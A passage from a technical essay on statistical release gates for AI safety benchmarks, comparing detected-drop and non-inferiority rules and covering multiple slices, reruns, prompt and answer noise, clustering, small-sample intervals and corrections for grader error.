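The gate next applies its rule to each slice. NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* suggests a maximum drop of 10 points for a quick check on 50 problems, 5 points for a standard check on 100, and 3 points for the full dataset. It can also add McNemar's test. It re-evaluates the old version each time instead of using a stored result, which doubles the evaluation work but means both versions run under the same conditions on the same day.

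Pan would set the limit by running one version repeatedly and ignoring any change within two standard deviations. This accounts for prediction noise but not for chance in which prompts were sampled. It is reasonable for a developer who only wants to know whether something broke on these particular prompts.

If the developer releases the candidate, its results become the next baseline only through a separate change to the stored file, which a colleague reviews. The reviewer sees the old and new figures side by side, so nobody can get a failing candidate through the gate by quietly overwriting the numbers it has to match. The same review applies to deliberate trade-offs, such as accepting a slightly lower safe-response rate in one category in return for fewer needless refusals. Deciding how often to renew the baseline is harder, because each accepted decline lowers the standard for the next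 candidate.

### How CIGate tests for a drop

*CIGate*, an open-source tool whose version 0.2.0 appeared in July 2026, puts this view into practice. The developer commits a baseline, and the tool compares every proposed change with it in each category of failure, such as hallucination or refusal. It first adjusts the scores for the grader's known error rates. It then applies a one-sided two-sample test, which in its usual form blocks a candidate when

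$$(\hat p_{\text{baseline}} - \hat p_{\text{candidate}}) - z \times SE > 0.02.$$

The 0.02 comes from the example configuration, which also sets the confidence level at 95%. CIGate calls these 2 points a tolerance, but they work as a margin. A two-sample test also ignores the pairing of results by prompt, which would raise the standard error in the worked example from 1.9 points to 2.6.

A gate that runs five independent tests at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. CIGate therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of categories. With five categories, each test uses a 1% level, and $z$ rises from 1.645 to about 2.33.

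CIGate's documentation includes a report from a demonstration with a simulated grader. In the demonstration, a developer told a question-answering system that citations are optional, and CIGate tested 60 of 300 cases.

| Category | Baseline pass rate | Candidate, adjusted | 95% interval | Change in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 98.9% | 37.0% | 11.1–59.0% | −61.9 | Block |
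| Citation error | 100% | 65.5% | 47.6–82.3% | −34.5 | Block |
| Refusal | 93.2% | 76.5% | 55.9–91.9% | −16.7 | Pass |
| Retrieval miss | 100% | 91.1% | 69.8–100% | −8.9 | Pass |
| Format violation | 98.9% | 95.0% | 88.2–100% | −3.9 | Pass |

The bottom row shows why the gate should use a statistical test. All 60 responses passed the format check, but the adjustment for a small sample put the estimate 3.9 points below the baseline. A 2-point tolerance without a test would have blocked the change.

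The refusal row is much less reassuring. Its interval implies a standard error of about 9 points, so only a measured drop of more than roughly $2 + 2.33 \times 9 \approx 23$ points would have blocked the change. The report marks a fall of 16.7 points "ok", although "undecided" would be more accurate.

CIGate's documentation also states that identical builds never cause a false block, however wide the intervals are. This is true if both builds give the same responses to the same cases and the tool scores them in the same way. The measured drop is then zero, and widening the interval around zero cannot establish a drop of more than 2 points. The claim fails for a live model whose answers vary between runs. It can also fail when the answers don't vary, because CIGate's instructions create the baseline from a full run, while the gate may test only a sample that happens to contain harder cases.

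Such a gate should rarely, rather than never, block an identical build. If the standard errors are right, an identical build has less than a 1% chance of failing in any given category and less than a 5% chance of failing overall across the five categories. A developer can check this by running the incumbent many times against its own baseline and counting the blocks. CIGate's documentation instead reports one live test of a real regression and one of a safe change. The tool blocked the regression, in which the citation pass rate had fallen from 0.94 to 0.24, at a cost of $0.39, and passed the safe change for $0.32. These costs support the argument that such gates are cheap, but one correct pass is very little evidence about the false-block rate.

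### Weak evidence and the defence of a first screen

The main objection is that a detected-drop rule is easier to pass with less data, so a developer with a poor benchmark can release a model more easily than one with a good benchmark. In CIGate's demonstration, the measured refusal score could have fallen by 20 points without a block, and with fewer cases it could have fallen further. Correcting for several categories makes the rule even easier to pass, because each added category raises the evidence needed in all the others. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that this let through even more harmful candidates. A developer who wanted an easy pass could delete prompts or divide the benchmark into more categories.

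Supporters reply that the gate is only a first screen before larger tests. It is meant to catch serious breakage within minutes of a change, while the cause is still easy to find. Alteron has a quick mode for proposed changes and a full one for releases, and CIGate can test a sample for each change and the whole set every night. GitHub's team used its offline test to decide whether to begin experiments with live traffic. A version could advance only if recall, the share of real secrets it caught, fell by no more than a preset amount.

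Some designs also guard against passing a candidate on thin evidence. Zeloni and colleagues' gate estimates the probability that the candidate is more than 3 points worse. By default, it blocks the candidate if that probability is 80% or more and sends it to a human reviewer if it is between 50% and 80%. CIGate gives no verdict on a category if the interval is too wide, but that safeguard seems weak, since the demonstration gave a verdict on an interval 48 points wide. Pan keeps absolute floors for a few measures that matter directly to users, including the refusal rate and hallucinations in high-severity cases.

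The reply is convincing for the many small changes that precede a release. Missing a 3-point decline on Tuesday does little harm if a test on thousands of prompts catches it on Friday. That later test needs to compare the candidate with the version users currently have, because a series of small declines could each have passed the daily screen. It also needs a different rule for inconclusive results, because no larger test follows the last gate before release and any decline it misses reaches users.

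## The case for requiring evidence that the new model is no worse

The last test before a release may well be inconclusive. In that case, the developer releases the candidate under a detected-drop rule but keeps the incumbent under a non-inferiority rule.

The best reason to keep the incumbent is that the developer knows more about it. People have used it for weeks or months, so its worst faults have had time to appear in complaints and incident reports. For the candidate, the developer has only test results. If those results are consistent with both a harmless change and a serious decline, releasing the candidate replaces a familiar risk with one that could be much larger.

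A non-inferiority rule also places the cost of weak evidence on the developer, who can add prompts, instead of on users, who cannot.

On this view, the developer in the worked example should hold the candidate back and run more prompts, because the first 200 cannot rule out a true decline of 6 points.

### A test from drug trials

Non-inferiority testing comes from medicine. If an effective treatment exists for a life-threatening disease, researchers usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's advice to companies, explains how to show that a new drug is not worse by more than a stated amount. With $C$ for the effect of the existing drug (the control), $T$ for the effect of the new one and $M$ for the margin, the two hypotheses are

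$$H_0: C - T \ge M, \qquad H_a: C - T < M.$$

The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is what researchers assume until the data contradict it. In an ordinary trial, they assume that the new drug has no effect, but in a non-inferiority trial they assume that it is worse than the existing drug by at least the margin, $M$. They calculate a confidence interval for $C - T$ and reject the null only if the interval's upper end is below $M$. In a release gate, $C$ is the incumbent model's safe-response rate and $T$ is the candidate's.

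In its 1998 statistical guidance for clinical trials, the FDA called it "inappropriate" to conclude that one drug is non-inferior to another because a test found no significant difference between them. OpenAI made much the same inference when it described GPT-5.6 Sol as performing "comparably" to its predecessor.

The FDA also usually allows only a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, compared with 5% in the worked example. At 2.5%, the candidate's lower bound would be −6.6 points instead of −6.1, and an equally safe candidate's chance of release would fall from 85% to 77%.

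The hardest part is choosing the margin. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier trials, an older drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

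It would be a bad idea for a developer to copy this calculation by allowing the candidate to lose half of what safety training had added to the safe-response rate. If training had raised the rate from 40% to 94%, the margin would be 27 points. The European Medicines Agency warns against this reasoning in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), because a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable.

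The EMA's draft is also a closer model for safety benchmarks because it covers comparisons of drug safety, which the FDA's guidance excludes, and bases the margin on how much extra risk is acceptable. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a meaningful loss, the EMA wants the company to say so rather than choose a margin that the trial can meet. A developer with 200 prompts faces the same temptation to choose a lenient margin, and a margin of 7 points would let the candidate in the worked example pass.

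Unlike ordinary tests for a difference, non-inferiority tests are easier to pass when measurement is careless, because careless measurement tends to make two treatments look alike. A grader that misses half of all unsafe responses would make a 6-point decline look like a 3-point one. A developer can check for this by running the gate on a version with a known fault, much as *LLM Readiness Harness* did when it removed safety constraints from a support-ticket system.

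*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) also describes the test for machine learning, specifically for prediction models where the candidate is cheaper or simpler than the model it would replace. Working gates sometimes require statistical evidence of improvement without requiring it for the claim that the candidate is no worse elsewhere. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the candidate must provide statistical evidence that it has improved, but the check on general tasks only requires that measured accuracy fall by no more than 2 points. The gate reports a confidence interval for that change but doesn't apply the limit to it.

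### Three rules that differ by one term

Zhang and colleagues write the competing rules in a way that makes the difference easy to see. Let $\hat D$ be the measured change in score, $\sigma$ its standard error, $z$ the multiplier for the chosen confidence level (1.645 for 95%) and $\varepsilon$ the margin (which they call a tolerance). The developer releases the candidate if

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Point estimate:} \quad & \hat D \ge -\varepsilon \\
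\text{No detected harm:} \quad & \hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon \\
\text{Non-inferiority:} \quad & \hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon
\end{aligned}$$

The first is the plain tolerance, and the second is the detected-drop rule. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, a 5-point margin and a 10-point standard error. They calculated the chance of release under the last two rules, and the chance under the first follows from the same normal model.

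| Rule | Measured change needed for release | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −5.0 points or better | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | −21.4 points or better | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | +11.4 points or better | 0.08% |

A candidate whose decline is four times the margin therefore passes the detected-drop rule more often than not. A slice of about 20 prompts could easily produce a 10-point standard error. Halving that error to 5 points would cut the chance of release under the detected-drop rule to 9%, and doubling it to 20 points would raise the chance to 81%.

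The middle column also shows that a candidate has to beat the incumbent by 11.4 points in the test to pass the non-inferiority rule. An equally safe candidate would do that only 13% of the time, so with this little data the rule comes close to banning releases.

### Testing many slices

Besides the one-slice gate discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues simulated gates with 8 and 32 slices. Each slice had 512 paired observations, and the margin was 2 points. The harmful candidate was 2.2 points worse than the incumbent on one slice and 8 points better on all the others. The safe candidate was 1 point better on every slice. They ran each setting 20,000 times.

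| Candidate and rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful, detected drop | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful, non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe, non-inferiority | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

(The figures are release rates. The non-inferiority rows use an exact binomial test at the 5% level.)

The detected-drop rule gets looser as slices are added because it uses the same Bonferroni correction as CIGate. With 32 slices, each test has to be significant at about 0.16% instead of 5%. This makes the rule less likely to block a safe candidate, but also less likely to block one that really is worse on one slice.

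The 99.7% pass rate is less alarming than it sounds, because this candidate was only 0.2 points beyond the margin and a detected-drop rule is meant to pass at least 95% of candidates exactly at the margin. A more useful measure is how far a slice must decline before the gate is more likely than not to block. By a normal approximation, that is about 3.5 points with one slice and 4.6 points with 32. The correction therefore makes the gate noticeably weaker, but the pass rate is high mostly because the gate blocks only when it detects a drop. Without the correction, this candidate would still pass about 93% of the time.

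A non-inferiority gate needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the candidate has to pass on every slice. Suppose the candidate's true decline exceeds the margin on self-harm prompts. The gate can release it only if the self-harm test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the candidate to pass on the other slices too can only lower that chance. This holds for any number of slices, even if their results are correlated. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection-union test.

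The same rule applies to drugs that must succeed on several outcomes. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains that no correction is needed because "only one path" leads to success.

Requiring every slice to pass reduces statistical power. A drug with an 80% chance of succeeding on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. In the simulation, the safe candidate's chance of release fell from 96% with one slice to 24% with 32. Adding an unnecessary correction cut that chance from 69% to 16% with eight slices, and with 32 slices none of the 20,000 trials ended in a release.

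A developer might want to make up for the lost power by relaxing the significance level of each test a little, say from 5% to 7%, but the FDA rejects this for drugs because it would weaken the evidence on each outcome, and each was included for a reason. Less power is lost when results on different slices rise and fall together, as they might if the slices were translations of the same prompts. In the extreme case, where all 32 slices shared the same random variation, Zhang and colleagues' safe candidate passed 96% of the time.

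A candidate can pass every slice and still be worse overall, since it could be slightly worse on each one but within the margin. A developer who wants to prevent that can also require the candidate to pass a test on its overall score.

### Trying many candidates

Developers often train several versions of a model and release whichever does best. If passing the gate is enough for release, every extra version is another chance for a harmful one to get through.

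Zhang and colleagues tested this with libraries of up to 100 candidates and 2,048 observations. Every candidate was 2.05 points worse than the incumbent, which made it slightly too harmful to release under the 2-point margin. Each one alone had less than a 4% chance of passing, but with 100 candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced that to 3.0%.

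The simulated candidates had independent results, so the figure is probably too high for real candidates. Versions saved from the same training run tend to resemble each other and would often pass or fail together, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Dividing the error rate among candidates makes the gate much harder to pass on a small benchmark. With 100 candidates, each test would use a 0.05% level, and the allowance for chance in the worked example would rise from 3.1 points to 6.1. An equally safe candidate would then have to outscore the incumbent by more than a point to pass.

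The developer can instead rank the candidates in advance and test them in that order, stopping at the first failure. The gate can release a harmful candidate only if it wrongly passes the first harmful one in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This method needs no correction for multiple tests, but one unlucky failure early in the list ends the search.

It is usually simpler to choose one candidate on separate development prompts and test only that one. The developer can compare as many versions as it likes on the development set. But splitting a small benchmark makes the final test less precise. If the developer set aside half of the 200 prompts for development, the standard error on the other half would rise to 2.6 points, and an equally safe candidate's chance of passing would fall from 85% to about 60%.

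### Rerunning a failed gate

Rerunning the gate on a candidate that has just failed is the same mistake with one candidate instead of many. Suppose the candidate's true decline equals the margin, so it has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the developer draws fresh prompts for each attempt and stops at the first pass, the candidate has a better than even chance of release within 14 attempts. Reusing the same prompts adds less random variation between attempts, but the developer is still choosing the luckiest set of responses.

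Drug manufacturers have done this with laboratory tests. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes firms that repeated a failed test until it passed and then ignored the failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". It expects a manufacturer to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to count every result, passing or failing. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the manufacturer must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

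Some repeat runs are legitimate. If an investigation finds a clear laboratory error, the FDA lets the retest replace the original result, provided the manufacturer keeps the original and records the reason. A developer whose grader crashed halfway through a run could reasonably do the same. A developer could also run every prompt five times and average the results, if it decided to do so before seeing any of them.

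Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer expecting to need several attempts divide the total error rate among them in advance. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, the chance of any false release is at most 5%. In the worked example, though, an equally safe candidate would then pass any one attempt only 54% of the time.

### Falling back to the incumbent

When a candidate fails, Zhang and colleagues' procedure returns the incumbent unchanged and ends the attempt. The developer can study the failure and repair the candidate, but the repaired version is a new candidate and needs either fresh test prompts or a place in a plan the developer made beforehand.

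The guarantee holds only if the gate falls back to the exact incumbent. The incumbent cannot be worse than itself, so the gate can cause harm only by passing a bad candidate. The old weights with a new system prompt, or a retrained copy, could be worse than the incumbent, so either would have to pass the gate like any other candidate.

The 5% limit applies to the chance that the procedure releases a harmful model, not to the share of released models that are harmful. Suppose half of a developer's candidates resemble the harmful model in the 32-slice simulation and half resemble the safe one. The non-inferiority gate would release 2.6% of the first group and 23.9% of the second, so about one in ten released models would be harmful. The detected-drop gate would release nearly all of both groups, so about half of its releases would be harmful.

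A developer could also treat passing the gate as permission to release the model, while keeping the right to hold it back for other reasons. Similarly, the EMA does not approve a drug automatically when a trial establishes non-inferiority, because it still has to weigh the drug's other benefits and risks.

### The cost of holding back safe models

The 32-slice gate blocked 76% of candidates that were better than the incumbent on every slice, which is a serious drawback. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that developers can certify language models this way on realistic budgets, and in their experiment with handwritten digits the gate kept the incumbent every time.

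Supporters reply that more data solves this problem. With 2,048 observations per slice instead of 512, the same safe candidate passed essentially every time, even with 32 slices. The developer can also merge slices in advance where the harms are similar, so that fewer tests can fail by chance.

Requiring evidence that the new model is no worse works well for a developer who can write thousands of prompts, but poorly for small categories. If a candidate breaks none of the 40 self-harm prompts in the worked example, the data are still consistent with a break rate of up to 7%. The candidate may therefore be unable to meet a 5-point margin in that category, however well it performs. The developer would have to add prompts, combine the category with another, or set a wider margin before the test and justify it.

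The value of switching from a detected-drop rule to a non-inferiority rule depends on how often candidates are harmful and how bad a false release is compared with a false block. With one 200-prompt benchmark and a 5-point margin, the switch blocks about an additional 15% of equally safe candidates and an additional 86% of candidates that are 6 points worse. If all candidates were of these two kinds and both errors were equally bad, the switch would be worthwhile once about 15% of candidates were harmful. If a false release were five times as bad as a false block, that threshold would fall to about 3%.

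The case for requiring this evidence is strong where mistakes are hard to undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a false release is permanent. If it only serves the model from its own computers, it can switch back within hours, though it cannot undo harm already done. For small daily changes that a later test will recheck, the requirement is likely to cause more harm through false blocks than it prevents.

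### When the incumbent is the problem

Supporters of a fixed threshold object that the incumbent may be a poor standard, and the objection also applies to a non-inferiority rule. The FDA recognises the same danger in drug trials. If the existing drug had no effect in the trial, showing that the new drug is nearly as good does not show that it works. The FDA therefore requires evidence from earlier trials that the existing drug works. The equivalent for a release gate is an absolute floor that both the incumbent and the candidate must meet, because an incumbent below the floor is not a safe fallback.

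The non-inferiority gate is harder to justify when the candidate includes an urgent fix. Suppose that a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, accounts for 10% of risky requests. The incumbent responds unsafely to 60% of these and the candidate to 5%, which would cut the unsafe-response rate across all risky requests by 5.5 percentage points. On the other 90%, suppose the candidate performs as it did in the worked example. The measured 3-point decline would add back 2.7 points. Even a 6.1-point decline, the worst that the confidence bound allows, would add back only about 5.5. If the harms are equally severe, the candidate is very probably the better model, but the gate would block it.

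Supporters of the rule have two reasonable answers. The first is to fix the problem outside the model, for example with a filter that catches the jailbreak before it reaches the incumbent. The developer then has time to test the candidate properly. A filter will not always work, because attackers may find a wording that it misses.

The other is to let a proven advantage count. The FDA accepts that a drug with an important advantage may justify a wider margin. The EMA is stricter. It does not let a company widen the margin when planning the trial for an advantage it only expects, and prefers to weigh the advantage after the trial has demonstrated it. A developer could follow the EMA by testing the jailbreak fix separately, then asking a named person to weigh that result against the failed check. If that person approves the release, the developer should record it as an exception and keep the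 margin at 5 points for the next candidate.

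## How much of a score change is noise, and how to set the tolerance

A gate that allows for noise needs an estimate of how far a score can move by chance. Many gates use a round number instead. NVIDIA's gate, for example, allows a 5-point drop on 100 problems. By Wang's rule of thumb, an unchanged model would drop by more than that about 2% of the time if it passes 94% of the problems, and about 14% of the time if it passes 70%. The same tolerance is therefore much stricter for some models than for others.

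*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that the statistical tools for measuring noise already exist but that evaluators have adopted them unevenly. That seems right about chance variation. Grader errors are harder to estimate, and measuring noise doesn't determine how much real decline a developer should accept.

| Source of error | Example | Do more prompts reduce it? | Do more answers per prompt reduce it? |
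|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Another 200 prompts would have been harder | Yes | No |
| Random variation between answers | The model refuses on one run and complies on the next | Yes | Yes |
| Related prompts | Five wordings of one request succeed or fail together | Only if they come from new requests | No |
| Grader error | The grader marks safe responses as unsafe | Only the random part | Only the random part |
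| Hardware or provider | The provider serves a compressed version of the model | No | No |

### Separating prompt noise from answer noise

A developer can separate the first two sources by running both versions several times. Suppose each version answers each of $n$ prompts $K$ times, and the developer averages the difference in pass rates over the prompts. The variance of that average is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}{n}.$$

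The between-prompt variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures the randomness of single answers, summed over the two versions.

In the worked example, 14 of the 200 prompts changed, which gives a total variance of about 0.07. Suppose 0.02 of this is variance between prompts and 0.05 is variance within them.

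| Answers per prompt | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1.0 point |

On these figures, if both versions are equally random, two runs of the incumbent would disagree on about 10 prompts, so rerun noise could account for most of the 14 changes. The benefit of sampling more answers also depends on how the variance is split. If it were 0.05 between prompts and 0.02 within them, five answers per prompt would cut the standard error only to 1.6 points.

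A developer can easily understate the standard error by treating 200 prompts with five answers each as 1,000 independent results. This gives a standard error of 0.8 points, but even unlimited answers per prompt could not reduce it below 1.0 point. Miller warns against pooling answers this way and recommends averaging them within each prompt first.

Those averages still contain some answer noise, so their spread overstates the between-prompt variance. With two answers per prompt, the estimate would be 0.045 instead of 0.02. Wang subtracts the leftover noise. One test used MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, with five answers per problem. Without this correction, the estimated variance had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

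Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise, even though it takes less compute than averaging repeated answers. His example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, and averaging can remove two-thirds of it. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer. The variance is still 1/4, but averaging can't remove any of it because it all lies between questions. The developer is also testing the model at a setting that users may never get.

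### Which noise counts

The right standard error depends on what the developer wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark's questions but not across that wider population.

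If a developer cares only about these 200 prompts, the standard error excludes the between-prompt term. It is then 1.6 points with one answer per prompt and 0.7 points with five. A release decision still requires the full formula, which includes that term.

Pan's limit of two standard deviations of repeated runs is too tight for comparing two single runs, because the baseline run is noisy too. In the example, the scores from repeated runs of one version would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.6. If the developer sets the limit at twice 1.1, an unchanged version will score below the baseline by more than the limit about 8% of the time, not the expected 2%.

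### Wang's measurements

Wang studied how large these components are in practice and whether they depend on which two models an evaluator compares. His "all-pairs paired" method takes the question-by-question results of many models on one benchmark and calculates the paired variance for every pair, leaving out pairs so far apart that the difference is obvious. Where the models answered each question more than once, he split the variance into its two parts. The data included millions of individual results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. On MATH500, he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model.

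The total noise was predictable from the benchmark's size and the models' accuracy, so he based his rule of thumb on them. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500 it was about twice as large, measured as a standard error. On the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. That comparison is probably the most similar to a release gate, since a candidate is often a further-trained copy of the incumbent, and the same prompts tend to be difficult for closely related models.

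This is encouraging for developers with small benchmarks, because they can reduce prediction noise without writing more prompts. But the finding depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same.

All of Wang's data also come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The toxicity study by Ma and colleagues suggests it may not always hold, since most of the new failures they examined were consistent, so averaging would not have removed them. A developer should therefore measure the split on its own safety benchmark, which takes only a few repeated runs of each version.

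### Related prompts

Safety benchmarks often contain several versions of the same request, such as translations or different jailbreak wordings, and a model tends to pass or fail them together.

Suppose the worked example consists of 40 harmful requests in five wordings each. If the 10 breaks come from 10 different requests, they are 10 fairly separate pieces of evidence. If they come from all five wordings of two requests, they are closer to two. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the differences within each group before squaring them:

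$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_{i} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

$d_i$ is the change on prompt $i$, $\bar d$ is the average change and $c$ runs over the groups. If the four fixes are in four other requests, the standard error is 1.8 points when the breaks are spread out and 3.6 points when they come from two requests. The score drops 3 points in both cases, but in the second the drop is smaller than one standard error.

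Adjustments of this size occur on real benchmarks. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that adjusting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. The adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has each math problem in several languages, and raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a related method, which repeatedly resamples whole groups, on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider for the 10-template sets and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates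 raised that to 85%, still well below 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, with all 40 tasks from one software project, intervals from resampling projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

Qiu's remedy is to borrow the missing information from earlier results. If $\rho$ is the correlation between prompts in the same group and each group has $m$ prompts, the standard error grows by a factor of about

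$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ estimated from 15 other questions, widening the intervals by this factor brought their coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests. Earlier results from 10 coding systems predicted the effect for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

A developer with results from several past versions could do the same, but should estimate $\rho$ from differences between versions rather than from single scores, which Qiu studied. Two versions may share weaknesses on a group of prompts, and part of the correlation then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

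### Intervals for small benchmarks

A confidence interval can be misleading even when its standard error is correct. The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of many independent results. The approximation is poor when there are few prompts or very few failures.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several types of interval on 80,000 simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They knew the model's true pass rate on each benchmark, so they could count how often each type of interval contained it. They also tested grouped questions and comparisons between two models. The normal intervals were too narrow throughout, and Miller's clustered version was also too narrow on small sets of grouped questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, did no better. If a model passes every prompt, every resample is also perfect,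 so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails of the distribution. But a release gate's 95% bounds lie in the tails, so the errors still affect it. The simulated pass rates were also spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which made most of them easier cases than safety scores. If a model's true safe-response rate is 98%, it will get a perfect score on 100 independent prompts 13% of the time, and the normal interval will then have zero width. An exact calculation shows that the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

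For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, using a standard error calculated from that rate instead of from the score. In the 98% case, it contains the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for a slice where the model passes all 20 prompts. For the incumbent's 188 passes in 200, it is 89.8% to 96.5%, compared with 90.7% to 97.3% when the standard error is calculated from the score. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true rates as equally likely, is almost identical to the Wilson interval in both cases.

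For two models tested on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing and gives the probability that one model is better than the other. It needs more computation, but they provide code. A simpler Bayesian calculation uses only the 14 changed prompts in the worked example. If every split between breaks and fixes was equally likely beforehand, there is a 94% probability that the candidate is worse than the incumbent.

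That figure depends on the starting assumption. A developer whose past updates rarely changed safety much could reasonably start from a narrower range and would get a lower probability. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the even starting point because the interval then depends on the benchmark results rather than the analyst's expectations. In a release gate, it also prevents anyone from adjusting the assumption to help a candidate pass.

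### Correcting for a fallible grader

More prompts do not remove a grader's consistent mistakes. Two rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it passes. If the true unsafe rate is $\pi$, the observed rate is

$$r = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

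$$\pi = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose the grader in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The candidate's observed unsafe rate of 9% then corresponds to a true rate of $0.06/0.87$, or about 6.9%, and five or six of its 18 "unsafe" responses were probably safe. If the grader's specificity then falls to 0.94, perhaps after an update, the same model's observed unsafe rate rises to 11.8%. The grader change alone lowers the score by 2.8 points, almost as much as the decline under investigation. A change like this can invalidate a stored baseline.

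With a stable grader, the correction makes the candidate look worse relative to the incumbent. The incumbent's unsafe rate drops from 6% to 3.4% and the candidate's from 9% to 6.8%, so the candidate's corrected rate is twice the incumbent's, and the difference grows from 3 points to 3.4. The standard error grows in the same proportion, so the evidence for a decline is as strong as before. But the lower confidence bound moves from −6.1 points to −7.0, further beyond the 5-point margin.

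A grader's specificity, the share of safe responses it passes, matters most when nearly all responses are safe. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety method for audio-language models, compared an LLM grader with human annotators on 500 responses and found 90.8% agreement. The grader caught 183 of the 186 responses that the annotators called unsafe, but it passed only 271 of the 314 they called safe, a specificity of 86%. At those rates, a model with a true unsafe rate of 6% would appear to have a rate of about 19%.

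Other graders miss violations more often than they flag acceptable responses, as Grok, Gemini and Fanar did in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark. Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false flag under one set of instructions, and about 5 when the instructions included examples. Changing the grader's prompt can therefore shift every score on a benchmark. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe financial advice, so a correction that is right overall may be wrong for a particular type of harm.

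To estimate the two rates, the developer needs a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that both people and the grader have labelled. A small sample adds error of its own. With $m_s$ safe and $m_u$ unsafe responses in the set, Lee and colleagues' variance formula, rewritten for an unsafe rate, gives

$$SE(\pi) = \frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-\pi)^2\,\text{sp}(1-\text{sp})}{m_s} + \dfrac{\pi^2\,\text{se}(1-\text{se})}{m_u}}}{\text{se} + \text{sp} - 1},$$

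where se and sp stand for sensitivity and specificity. If the developer knew both rates exactly, the standard error of the candidate's corrected rate would be 2.3 points. With 100 labelled responses of each kind it would be 3.0, and nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty about specificity. Labelling 180 safe and 20 unsafe responses would bring it down to 2.7. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each and using the results to decide which kind to label next.

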